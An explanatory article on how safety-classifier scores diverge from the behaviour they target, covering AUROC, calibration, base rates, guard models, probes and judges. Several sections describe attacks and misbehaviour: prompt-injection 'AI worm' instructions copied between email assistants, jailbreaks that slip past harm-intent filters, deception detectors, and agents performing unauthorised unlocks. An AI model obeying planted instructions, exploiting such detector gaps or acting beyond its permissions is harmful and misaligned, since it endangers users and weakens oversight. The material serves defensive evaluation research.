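# How Classifier Scores Can Diverge from the Behaviour They Measure in Safety Systems

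## What a classifier score is and how it becomes a decision

A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a computer program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people or other programs have already sorted. Most classifiers produce a number, called the classifier score, which is higher the more an input resembles the positive examples from training. A separate rule then turns the score into a yes or a no.

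Many safety systems for online platforms and AI products use scores of this kind. Social networks score posts for harassment. AI companies score requests to their chatbots for signs that the user wants help with a cyberattack, and they score the chatbots' answers both to train the models and to test them. The operator wants to prevent some real-world behaviour, called the target behaviour, such as one person terrorising another or a break-in at a hospital's network. Nobody can observe this behaviour when the decision is made, so the system acts on a number it computes from a text, an image or a record of a model's internal state. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics as related cases of one measurement problem, in which the number can improve while the property it is meant to measure stays uncertain.

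### One message, from behaviour to action

Suppose a classifier is meant to detect intimidation on a chat platform, and one user writes to another, "I know which bus you take home. See you tonight." Whether this message is intimidation depends on who the two people are. Flatmates, for example, might send it when making plans for dinner.

The platform starts with a written policy, such as a ban on threatening other users with violence. A rule short enough to apply will leave out some of the behaviour the platform wants to prevent. This message may fall outside the rule because it never mentions violence.

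To train a classifier, the platform has annotators read a sample of old messages and record whether each one breaks the policy. This yes or no is the proxy label. An annotator who sees only the text doesn't know the history between the two people, which is the one fact that would settle the case. The annotator is now often a model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes labelling data for a moderation model by having several of the team's own language models vote on each item, with a small set of human annotations as the reference.

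*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that traditional classifier training does not use the text of the policy. The classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so it does not learn anything that the policy covers but the examples do not. OpenAI's alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a language model that takes both the policy and the content as input. It is easier to update, but OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

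The classifier gives the message about the bus a score of 0.70. A single score doesn't show the reasons behind it, or whether the harm is likely but small or unlikely but grave. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters on its Gemini models, illustrates this with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may well find the second more severe.

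The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags an item. If the operator sets it at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same flag, which doesn't show how high the score was. The decision also depends on which score the operator compares with the threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample response that the filter blocked with a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. A rule that required a high severity score would have allowed the same response.

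A flag is only an entry in a record. A separate rule determines whether it leads to deletion, a warning, human review or no action. If a customer organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email. If the requests continue, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access, usually after seven days. Under that rule a single high-risk request has no consequence, so at this last step a flagged message may get no response.

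### Measuring a classifier on ten messages

The usual measures are easiest to understand with a small invented example. In this example, the policy bans threats against other people, and a human has checked every message for violations.

| Message | Breaks the policy? | Score | Half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat that names the victim's street | yes | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| A threat to beat up a classmate | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
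| A news report that quotes a threat | no | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A veiled threat about a bus route | yes | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| A gamer urging a teammate to kill the dragon | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A threat in unfamiliar slang | yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A complaint about a referee | no | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A film review | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A recipe | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A train timetable | no | 0.05 | 0.025 |

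With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags the top five messages. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, here two of six, or 33%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, here one of four, or 25%. Many papers instead give recall, the share of harmful items it does flag, here 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here three of five, or 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes both false flags and increases precision to 100%, but the system then misses half the threats.

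AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Four threats and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. The two plain threats each score above all six harmless messages, the veiled one scores above five and the slang one above four. The threat therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

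That calculation used only the order of the scores, not their size. The last column of the table halves every score, and the AUROC is still 0.875 because the messages stay in the same order. *proxymate* (2026) states the general result that applying a strictly increasing function h to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, because one score exceeds another exactly when h of the first exceeds h of the second. With the halved scores, however, the threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, so the false positive rate drops to zero and the miss rate rises to 100%. Error rates can shift in the same way when a supplier replaces a model and its customers keep their old thresholds.

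Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores, read as probabilities, match how often the label is true at each score. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the messages that score around 0.8 break the policy. In the table, the top five messages average 0.79 but only 60% are violations, so their scores are too high. The bottom five average 0.21 and 20% are violations, which is about right, though ten messages are far too few for a serious test. Halving every score lowers the top five's average to about 0.40, which is too low for a group with 60% violations, but leaves AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of calibration. Recalibration also can't fix a classifier that ranks badly, for which *proxymate* recommends retraining, new features or a different model.

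Hu's July 2026 benchmark, *Safety-Flag*, shows that a model's false-alarm rate, miss rate and calibration can differ widely in quality. Hu gave six general-purpose language models just under 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful, and asked for a decision on each. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo missed the largest share of harmful items even though its probabilities were the most reliable, with the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked.

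All six models were overconfident, and Hu corrected this with temperature scaling. The method converts a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), divides by a constant T and converts back. When T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. Hu's fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No decision changed, because the threshold was 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, and dividing by T doesn't move any score across that point. With a threshold of 0.9, decisions could have changed. When T is 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, so an item that was flagged before scaling would no longer be flagged unless the operator also lowered the threshold.

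### Rare violations and the base rate

Violations are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set in which half the items are harmful, so a larger share of a classifier's flags will be wrong. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages violate the policy, a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will raise 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of its 10,890 flags will be correct.

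In general, with a share π of violations, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless items, the same classifier has a precision of 98.9%. Its miss rate, false positive rate and AUROC do not depend on the proportion of harmful items, so none of them shows that precision falls when harmful items are rarer. Accuracy is misleading here, because the classifier is right on 98.99% of the million messages, while a program that never flags anything is right on 99.9%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

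The assumed rate of one violation in a thousand may be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At these rates, the imaginary classifier above would have a precision of 4.3% on suicidal messages and 0.9% on psychosis and mania. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

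Research papers still often report results on balanced data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies detectors for misbehaviour that a model shows only rarely, and tests them on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Its two measures, AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, are legitimate on such data because neither changes with the proportion of positives. But a 1% false positive rate is what produced the 9,990 false flags. Some developers instead report the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it ranges from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Unlike AUROC, this measure falls when positives are scarcer in the test data, so part of a gap like that can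 come from the test set rather than the classifier.

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged messages. It would be far too low for closing accounts automatically, because 92% of flagged messages are not violations. It is fairly good for a first pass, since the classifier cuts a million messages to about 11,000 while keeping 90% of the violations, and a slower, more careful reviewer can then read only those. OpenAI takes this approach to biology and self-harm, using small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content that a reasoning model then reviews.

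Hu combines the two error rates into an expected loss per item: (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. When π is 1% and λ is 10, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six models, about 0.15, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. A moderator that never flags anything has an expected loss of 0.10. At that base rate, a moderator with a 10% false alarm rate is therefore worse than no moderator, unless a miss counts for considerably more than ten false alarms.

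### Guard models, probes, reward models and judges

Around AI systems the same kind of score does four different jobs.

A guard model is a separate model that classifies an AI system's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard is a recent example with public weights. Its policy lists violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks (attempts to override the model's instructions). The version that generates its verdict as text gives a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe), then a category and, for answers, whether the AI refused. This output contains no numerical score, but Hu derives a guard's score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its two possible verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

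The middle grade, "controversial", lets the operator set part of the threshold. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On the Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, so an operator who has to choose one mode beforehand should expect a lower average.

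A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. The best probes performed as well as a full language model used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The team chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and misses on a validation set, with the most weight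 on false positives from ordinary, harmless traffic. This weighting makes sense because harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false positives.

A reward model is a learned scorer whose output another model is trained to raise. It is usually trained on comparisons, in which a person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between rewards matters, so rewards of 7 and 5 imply that A wins 88% of the time, and so do rewards of 2 and 0. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, a single reward is therefore not the probability that an answer is good, and using it as a safety gate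 requires a calibration step. Tests of reward models also mostly measure ranking. In most parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025), the model has to give the one correct answer out of four the highest score, so guessing gets 25%.

A judge is a classifier or language model that grades answers in a safety evaluation. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge, prompted to label each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. An answer counted as safe if it contained nothing unsafe or if it refused an unsafe request, and as invalid if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence. The published result is the share of answers with each label.

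The same model can be used for several of these purposes. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical AI models, used Qwen3Guard as its judge, and the Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as a reward signal to train a chatbot to be safer. If a developer uses the same guard model for training and evaluation, training will not penalize the harms that the guard model misses, and the evaluation will not detect them.

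### Permitted content and passed content

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents the company's free moderation service, which covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For each input, the service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The documentation shows the full result for a frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 and is marked yes, graphic violence scores 0.38 and is marked no, and the overall flag is "true".

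The flag on the film's battle scene is correct, because the category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. But that doesn't mean anyone should block the film. The same is true of a news report with a photograph of a bombed street, since a newspaper's site exists to publish such reports. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing.

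Content is permitted if the written policy allows it, and passed if the system's final decision lets it through, whether or not the policy permits it. The bombing photograph is permitted, but it does not pass if the site's filter blocks everything that scores above 0.8 for violence. A threat in unfamiliar slang that scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.5 passes, even though no policy permits it.

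The distinction also determines what counts as an error. The flag on the photograph is a true positive for the category "violence" but a false positive under the newspaper's policy. In the table of ten messages, the news report that quotes a threat counts as a false positive because the column records policy violations. If the annotator had recorded whether each message contains a threat, precision would have been 80% instead of 60%, with the same scores.

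Prohibited content can also pass when the detector scores it correctly. Google's business platform lets some customers choose a setting that returns the scores without blocking anything, so that they can apply their own rules. A response that scores 0.95 for dangerous content then goes out unless the customer has written a rule that blocks it. Other content passes without being assessed. OpenAI's service checks only text for hate, so a picture of a racist slogan sent without accompanying text gets a hate score of 0.

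## When the label stands for something other than the behaviour

Error rates and AUROC compare a classifier's scores with recorded labels, so they measure performance on the behaviour only as well as the labels capture it. In the table of ten messages, a human had checked every row against the policy. Labels for large datasets often come from something easier to record, such as a phrase in the text or another program's output. If the same feature of the text drives both the label and the score, the two will agree, but their agreement is weak evidence about the behaviour.

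Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination, a term that dates to at least the 1940s. The criterion is the standard they judge a test against. In the strict sense given in McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment*, the criterion is contaminated when it comes partly or wholly from the test itself. Suppose a company compares its entrance test with supervisors' ratings of the people it hired. If the supervisors have seen the test results, their ratings will tend to match those results, and the test will look accurate even if it isn't.

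A criterion can also leave out part of what matters, which is called criterion deficiency. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates both faults with grades from job training. The grades may depend more on verbal ability than the job does (contamination), and the tests behind them may omit equipment handling (deficiency). Threat labels can have both faults. Annotators who react to swearing will label some harmless rants as threats, and annotators who don't know the two people involved will miss the veiled threat about the bus.

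Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured the effect of contamination within a single group of 110 people. Each participant gave a life-history interview and then answered ten diagnostic questions about depression. Language models predicted the diagnostic score from the transcript of one interview or the other. Predictions from the diagnostic interview were nearly perfect, unsurprisingly, since the score came from those same answers. The team then compared the predictions with a separate self-report questionnaire, and those from both interviews matched it about equally well, with correlations of around 0.54. The near-perfect result shows that a language model can score an interview much as a human rater would, but using the diagnostic interview made the models no better at recognising depression by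 an independent measure.

### A perfect AUROC with no guarantee behind it

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, applies the idea to safety filters. Xiao proves that a perfect AUROC against a proxy label guarantees nothing about the AUROC against the behaviour. The proof uses an artificial population of items:

1. Each item has two independent random numbers, S and U, both uniform between 0 and 1.
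2. The classifier's score is S.
3. The proxy label is "yes" when S is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.
4. The behaviour label equals the proxy label when U is at most a, where a is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. When U is above a, the behaviour label is the opposite of the proxy label.

Every item with the proxy label "yes" scores above every item with the proxy label "no", so the proxy AUROC is 1 for any value of a.

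To find the AUROC for the behaviour, divide the scores into an upper half (above 1/2) and a lower half. Among items with the behaviour, a share a lies in the upper half and a share 1 − a in the lower half. Among items without it, the shares are the other way round. Now draw one item of each kind at random. If they come from different halves, the one from the upper half scores higher. If they come from the same half, each is equally likely to score higher. The item with the behaviour therefore has the higher score with probability

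a × a + ½ × a(1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)a = a

With a = 0.6, the calculation looks like this:

| Item with the behaviour | Item without it | Share of pairs | Chance that the item with the behaviour scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | Lower half | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Upper half | Upper half | 0.24 | ½ | 0.12 |
| Lower half | Lower half | 0.24 | ½ | 0.12 |
| Lower half | Upper half | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

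The products add up to 0.6, only a little better than chance. At a = 0.5 the score contains no information about the behaviour, and at a = 0 every item with the behaviour scores below every item without it. A developer who has only the proxy labels sees an AUROC of 1 in all these cases, so cannot tell which one applies.

Xiao calls an evaluation contaminated if it uses the proxy as its label, the proxy correlates positively with a surface feature that raises the score, and the proxy sometimes disagrees with the behaviour. Almost any evaluation of a useful classifier against an imperfect label meets these conditions, and contamination in this sense need not do any damage. In another of Xiao's examples, the behaviour occurs when S is above 3/4. The proxy then mislabels a quarter of the items, but the AUROC is 1 against both the proxy and the behaviour.

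A proxy AUROC is close to the AUROC for the behaviour if positive items have nearly the same score distribution under the proxy label as under the behaviour label, and so do negative items. Let ε₊ be the total variation distance between the scores of items with the behaviour and the scores of items with a positive proxy label. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of scores. Let ε₋ be the same distance for the negative items. The two AUROCs then differ by at most ε₊ + ε₋. With a = 0.6, both distances are 0.4, so the bound is 0.8, and the actual gap is 0.4.

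Checking this condition requires behaviour labels for at least a sample of the same items. High agreement between the two labels isn't enough when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour and the positive proxy label each occur in 0.5% of items, the labels can agree on 99% of items even when no item is positive on both.

### Label errors that flatter and label errors that don't

Some wrong labels make a classifier look worse than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work this out for scores that are supposed to detect when a language model has given a wrong answer. Suppose the labelling errors are independent of the score among items with the same true label, as they would be if an annotator occasionally pressed the wrong key. Let p be the share of positive labels that are correct and q the share of negative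 labels that are correct. Their formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC − ½ = (true AUROC − ½) × (p + q − 1)

If the true AUROC is 0.90, p is 0.90 and q is 0.95, the measured AUROC is 0.84. Errors of this kind shrink every classifier's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the best classifier still scores highest on a large enough test set, as long as p + q is above 1.

The independence assumption fails when something in the text affects both the score and the labelling errors. In Xiao's construction it fails completely, because the proxy label is a function of the score. Santilli and colleagues found a real case in which answer length affects both. Some uncertainty scores multiply the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. Some automatic labels measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a short reference answer, so they tend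 to mark longer answers as wrong. With those labels, counting an answer's words or characters was competitive with uncertainty methods. When a language model judged correctness instead, counting performed worst.

Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them. But they warn that errors in the score and the label are likely to correlate again if the same language model supplies both. This warning also applies to safety testing.

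### A filter that measured copying

Xiao's practical example is DonkeyRail, a public filter from research on AI worms. In a worm attack, someone plants an instruction in an email. An AI assistant reads the email while drafting a reply and copies the instruction into the reply, where the next assistant reads it. DonkeyRail checks for replies that repeat earlier emails. It compares each reply with ten retrieved emails on three standard measures of textual overlap and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

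The filter has an AUROC of 0.998 on its stored test set of 2,995 replies. The labels in that set exactly match the presence of one fixed phrase. A reply containing the phrase repeats planted text, and the score measures repeated text. Neither the label nor the score depends on whether the next assistant would follow the instruction.

Xiao measured that directly, with a harmless instruction. An email assistant received nine invented background emails, a tenth containing the planted instruction, and a new message with a ticket number and a request to confirm a meeting. The instruction was to add seven to the ticket number, put the result on a separate line and pass the procedure on. The assistant's reply then replaced the tenth email in a second assistant's input, and the second assistant's reply replaced it in a third's. Each assistant got a new ticket number, so none could produce the right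 answer by copying an earlier one. Xiao counted the first assistant's reply as functional if both later assistants computed the correct new number.

Xiao tried 72 versions of the instruction on each of two models. GPT-6.1 Sol produced no functional replies, and GPT-6 Luna produced 19. DonkeyRail flagged 11 of the 19 at its default threshold of 0.5. One of the 8 it missed scored 0.013, and both later assistants carried out the instruction in it.

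Xiao also had each model write 192 replies to legitimate requests, some of which asked for text from an earlier email. DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's replies (36%) and 98 of Sol's (51%).

| Legitimate task (48 replies per model) | Luna replies flagged | Sol replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confirmation | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 2 |
| Word-for-word quotation | 37 | 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 | 48 |

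Nearly all the false alarms came from tasks where the user had asked for text to be copied. Luna reproduced the whole requested text in 30 of its quotation and template replies, and DonkeyRail flagged all 30.

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. For each model, Xiao set a new threshold just above the fourth-highest score among another 192 legitimate replies, so at most three of those replies could raise an alert. DonkeyRail then caught only 1 of the 19 functional replies. It also still flagged 15 of the 192 legitimate Luna replies in the test, which used new request templates and email formats.

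A different threshold would not have helped much, because the scores of functional and legitimate replies overlap too heavily. The AUROC between the two groups was 0.64, and in an earlier run with other legitimate tasks it was 0.41, which is below chance. The score did better among the 72 Luna replies to the planted instruction, where it separated functional replies from the rest with an AUROC of 0.72.

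Xiao warns against reading the fall from 0.998 to 0.64 as the size of the contamination, because the two figures come from different sets of replies and none of the new Luna replies contains the old phrase. A clean comparison would need both labels on the same replies, but nobody recorded what later assistants did with the old ones. The experiment is also narrow, with one arithmetic task, synthetic emails and 19 functional replies, all from a single model. Xiao gave every reply directly to the next assistant, whereas a real assistant might never retrieve it. Half of the legitimate requests called for heavy copying, so 36% is not an estimate of the false positive rate on ordinary email.

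### Harmful requests and harmful answers

DonkeyRail's proxy label was crude, but Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a gap even with a much more sensible label, whether a request is harmful. A request for help with a crime is harmful however the chatbot responds, but whether the response counts as harmful also depends on the model, how it picks its words and the judge who labels the response. A developer who has validated a filter on harmful requests has therefore not shown that it stops successful jailbreaks.

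The team took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak. Because both versions contain the same request, topic cannot explain a difference between them. Before the model wrote anything, the team computed a score from its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. They had trained the score on a separate dataset to tell harmful requests from safe ones. The model then answered, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

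The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. They also made harmful requests look safer, and the AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. That is still high enough for the detector to seem useful, but among the 100 harmful requests inside a jailbreak, the AUROC for separating the 27 successful attempts from the 73 failed ones was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). A randomly chosen failed attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time.

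This ranking matters when the score is used as a filter. The team set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless requests, and it flagged 5.7% of the harmless requests held back for checking. The filter blocked 42.5% of the failed attempts (31 of 73) but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). Of the 65 attempts it let through, 23 succeeded, a success rate of 35%, compared with 27% before filtering.

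The filter still helped, cutting the number of successful jailbreaks from 27 to 23. Random blocking that affected as many harmless users would have stopped one or two, so the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many. An operator may also want to know about failed attempts, for instance to close the accounts of people who keep trying. Harmful intent is the right label for that purpose, and the score measures it well.

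The model's internal signals also contained the information that the filter lacked. When Luo and colleagues trained a new score on the same signals, with success as the label, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests left out of training, 0.875 on kinds of jailbreak left out of training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of 350 jailbreak prompts. However, success labels apply to only one model, so a new model needs new labels. The same jailbreaks succeeded 27% of the time on Llama, 70% on a Mistral model and 10% on a Qwen model.

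The cause of the reversed ranking is unknown. One plausible reason is that Llama's refusals depend partly on the signals that the score measures. Llama would then refuse most requests with strong signals of harm, and the successes would come from requests with weak signals. Llama Guard's assessment of the prompts fits this explanation, because it comes from a separate model and its outcome AUROC was 0.507, almost chance. However, scores from the Mistral and Qwen models also ranked Llama's outcomes backwards (0.292 and 0.172), so this explanation works only if different models have similar signals.

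Other work shows that recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the two have distinct internal representations and do not always correlate strongly. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to a harmful answer even though a probe partway through the model had classified them as dangerous. A filter based on that probe could have caught those 62, so successful attacks do not always get low harm scores.

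The reversal recurred in most of Luo and colleagues' further tests. Across stronger attacks, the pooled outcome AUROC was 0.313. In nine combinations of scoring model and target model, six results were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. However, these tests reuse many of the same requests, and the team estimates that the strong-attack and cross-model results together are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results.

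The outcome labels are also a weakness, because they all come from automated judges and no human audited them. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, although the outcome AUROC was again 0.220. With so few successes, the direction of the result is much more certain than its exact size.

### Construct, outcome and decision validity

Luo and colleagues distinguish three claims that a developer might make for a safety score. Construct validity, as they use the term, means that the score ranks items correctly by its training label. Outcome validity means that it ranks them by what actually happened, for a named model and judge. Decision validity means that a chosen threshold keeps its error rates in use. (Psychologists use "construct validity" more broadly, for whether a test score supports conclusions about an underlying trait.)

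| Claim | DonkeyRail, on Luna's replies where available | Score for harmful intent, on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | AUROC 0.998 on the stored test set | AUROC 0.936 for plain requests, 0.803 inside a jailbreak |
| Outcome validity | AUROC 0.72 among replies to the planted instruction, 0.64 against legitimate replies | AUROC 0.220 |
| Decision validity | False positive rate below 2% intended, 7.8% observed | False positive rate of 5% intended, 5.7% observed |

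Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. The filter for harmful intent stayed close to its intended false positive rate but let through 85% of the successful attempts. The false positive rate was measured on requests similar to those used to set the threshold. New kinds of data can make a threshold unreliable and reveal that a classifier relies on cues it learned in training that are unrelated to harm.

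Decision validity also requires counting the errors at the threshold in use. Xiao found that DonkeyRail's published error rates came from interpolating between points on a curve, and that at least one of the two rates was wrong in each of the 21 published versions. For one version, the published false positive rate was 50%, while a direct count gives 1.5%.

Some behaviours are hard to label reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that many supposed examples have another explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following the instruction. A prompt can also change what a model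 treats as true, in which case its false statement is not a lie. A detector could score well on all these examples and still miss strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to check.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, avoids the question of intent. Its labels record whether an agent materially misled the user about the task, its own actions or their results, judged against a log of what happened. A false report does not count if it rests on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to doubt. These labels are easier to defend because they describe observable behaviour, but success on them is evidence about misleading statements in general, which may have little to do with the deliberate scheming that concerns Smith and colleagues.

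### When permission lies outside the text

Even a better text classifier couldn't tell whether the message about the bus is a threat or two flatmates' plan for dinner, because the text doesn't contain the deciding fact. Xiao gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose a classifier receives exactly the same input in two situations, and the action is permitted in the first but forbidden in the second. A classifier that always treats the same input alike is wrong in one of them. A classifier that allows the action at random with probability p is right with probability p in the first situation and 1 − p in the second. If the two situations are equally common, its average accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because neither adds the missing fact to the input.

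The remedy is to give the classifier the missing information. Xiao built 64 pairs of requests to share contact details. The requests in each pair had identical text, but a separate policy allowed one and forbade the other. A rule that ignored the policy got 64 of the 128 cases right, and a rule that consulted it got all 128 right. These results follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they show what information the decision needs but not how well a real model would use it.

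Test sets have the same problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public safety benchmarks follow inconsistent policies. A guard model that isn't given a benchmark's policy can lose points on borderline items for that reason alone.

Many models make poor use of the policy they are given. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, paired the same image with different policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude image, while one for a family platform forbids it. A model earned credit for a pair only if it got both decisions right, which independent coin flips would do 25% of the time. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, so it rarely changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5%. The best result, 72.1%, came from a small model that Song and colleagues trained on similar matched pairs.

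A test with text gave similar results. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Chaowei Xiao (2026) took content that broke a listed rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to follow user-supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules without changing the policy's meaning lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

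Ordinary software can check a permission that has exact terms. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested how AI agents that control physical devices handle requests to unlock something. The agents' instructions listed all seven conditions for unlocking, but the agents still carried out 25% of unauthorised requests on average, and one model unlocked in 106 of 120 trials. Adding a separate language model to check each request against the policy reduced the average to 18%. Two of the six models tested in that role allowed more than 40% of unauthorised requests, and another rejected 40% of legitimate ones. A conventional program that compared each condition with the system's recorded state allowed no unauthorised requests. Such a program needs a record of the relevant facts, and a chat platform is unlikely to have a record of who shares a flat.

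## Misleading cues, new data and shifting thresholds

A classifier can learn the wrong cues even when its training labels are correct. Training rewards it only for sorting the training examples correctly, and in any set of examples some features accompany the behaviour without being part of it. For example, threats often contain the word "kill", but so do gamers' messages about fighting dragons. If the training set has many threats and few gaming messages, a classifier that relies on the word will do well in training and badly on a gaming platform. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

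### How a cue earns weight

Naive Bayes, a simple text classifier, illustrates the arithmetic. It gives each word a weight, the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in positive examples divided by its frequency in negative ones, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose "kill" occurs in 30% of the threats in the training set and 1% of the harmless messages. Its weight is ln(30) = 3.4, which by itself raises the probability of a threat from 50% to 97%. If 20% of harmless messages on the gaming platform contain the word, the right weight there is ln(1.5) = 0.4, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%. Although every training label was correct, the choice of harmless training messages made the weight too high for the platform.

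Larger models don't compute this ratio, but the same imbalance in the data biases them in the same direction. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this imbalance in the data used to train AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. The attacks are full of phrases such as "ignore instructions", but few harmless examples use similar wording. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the input, so position becomes another cue. An agent trained on such data can obey an attack that avoids the usual phrases and refuse harmless text that contains them.

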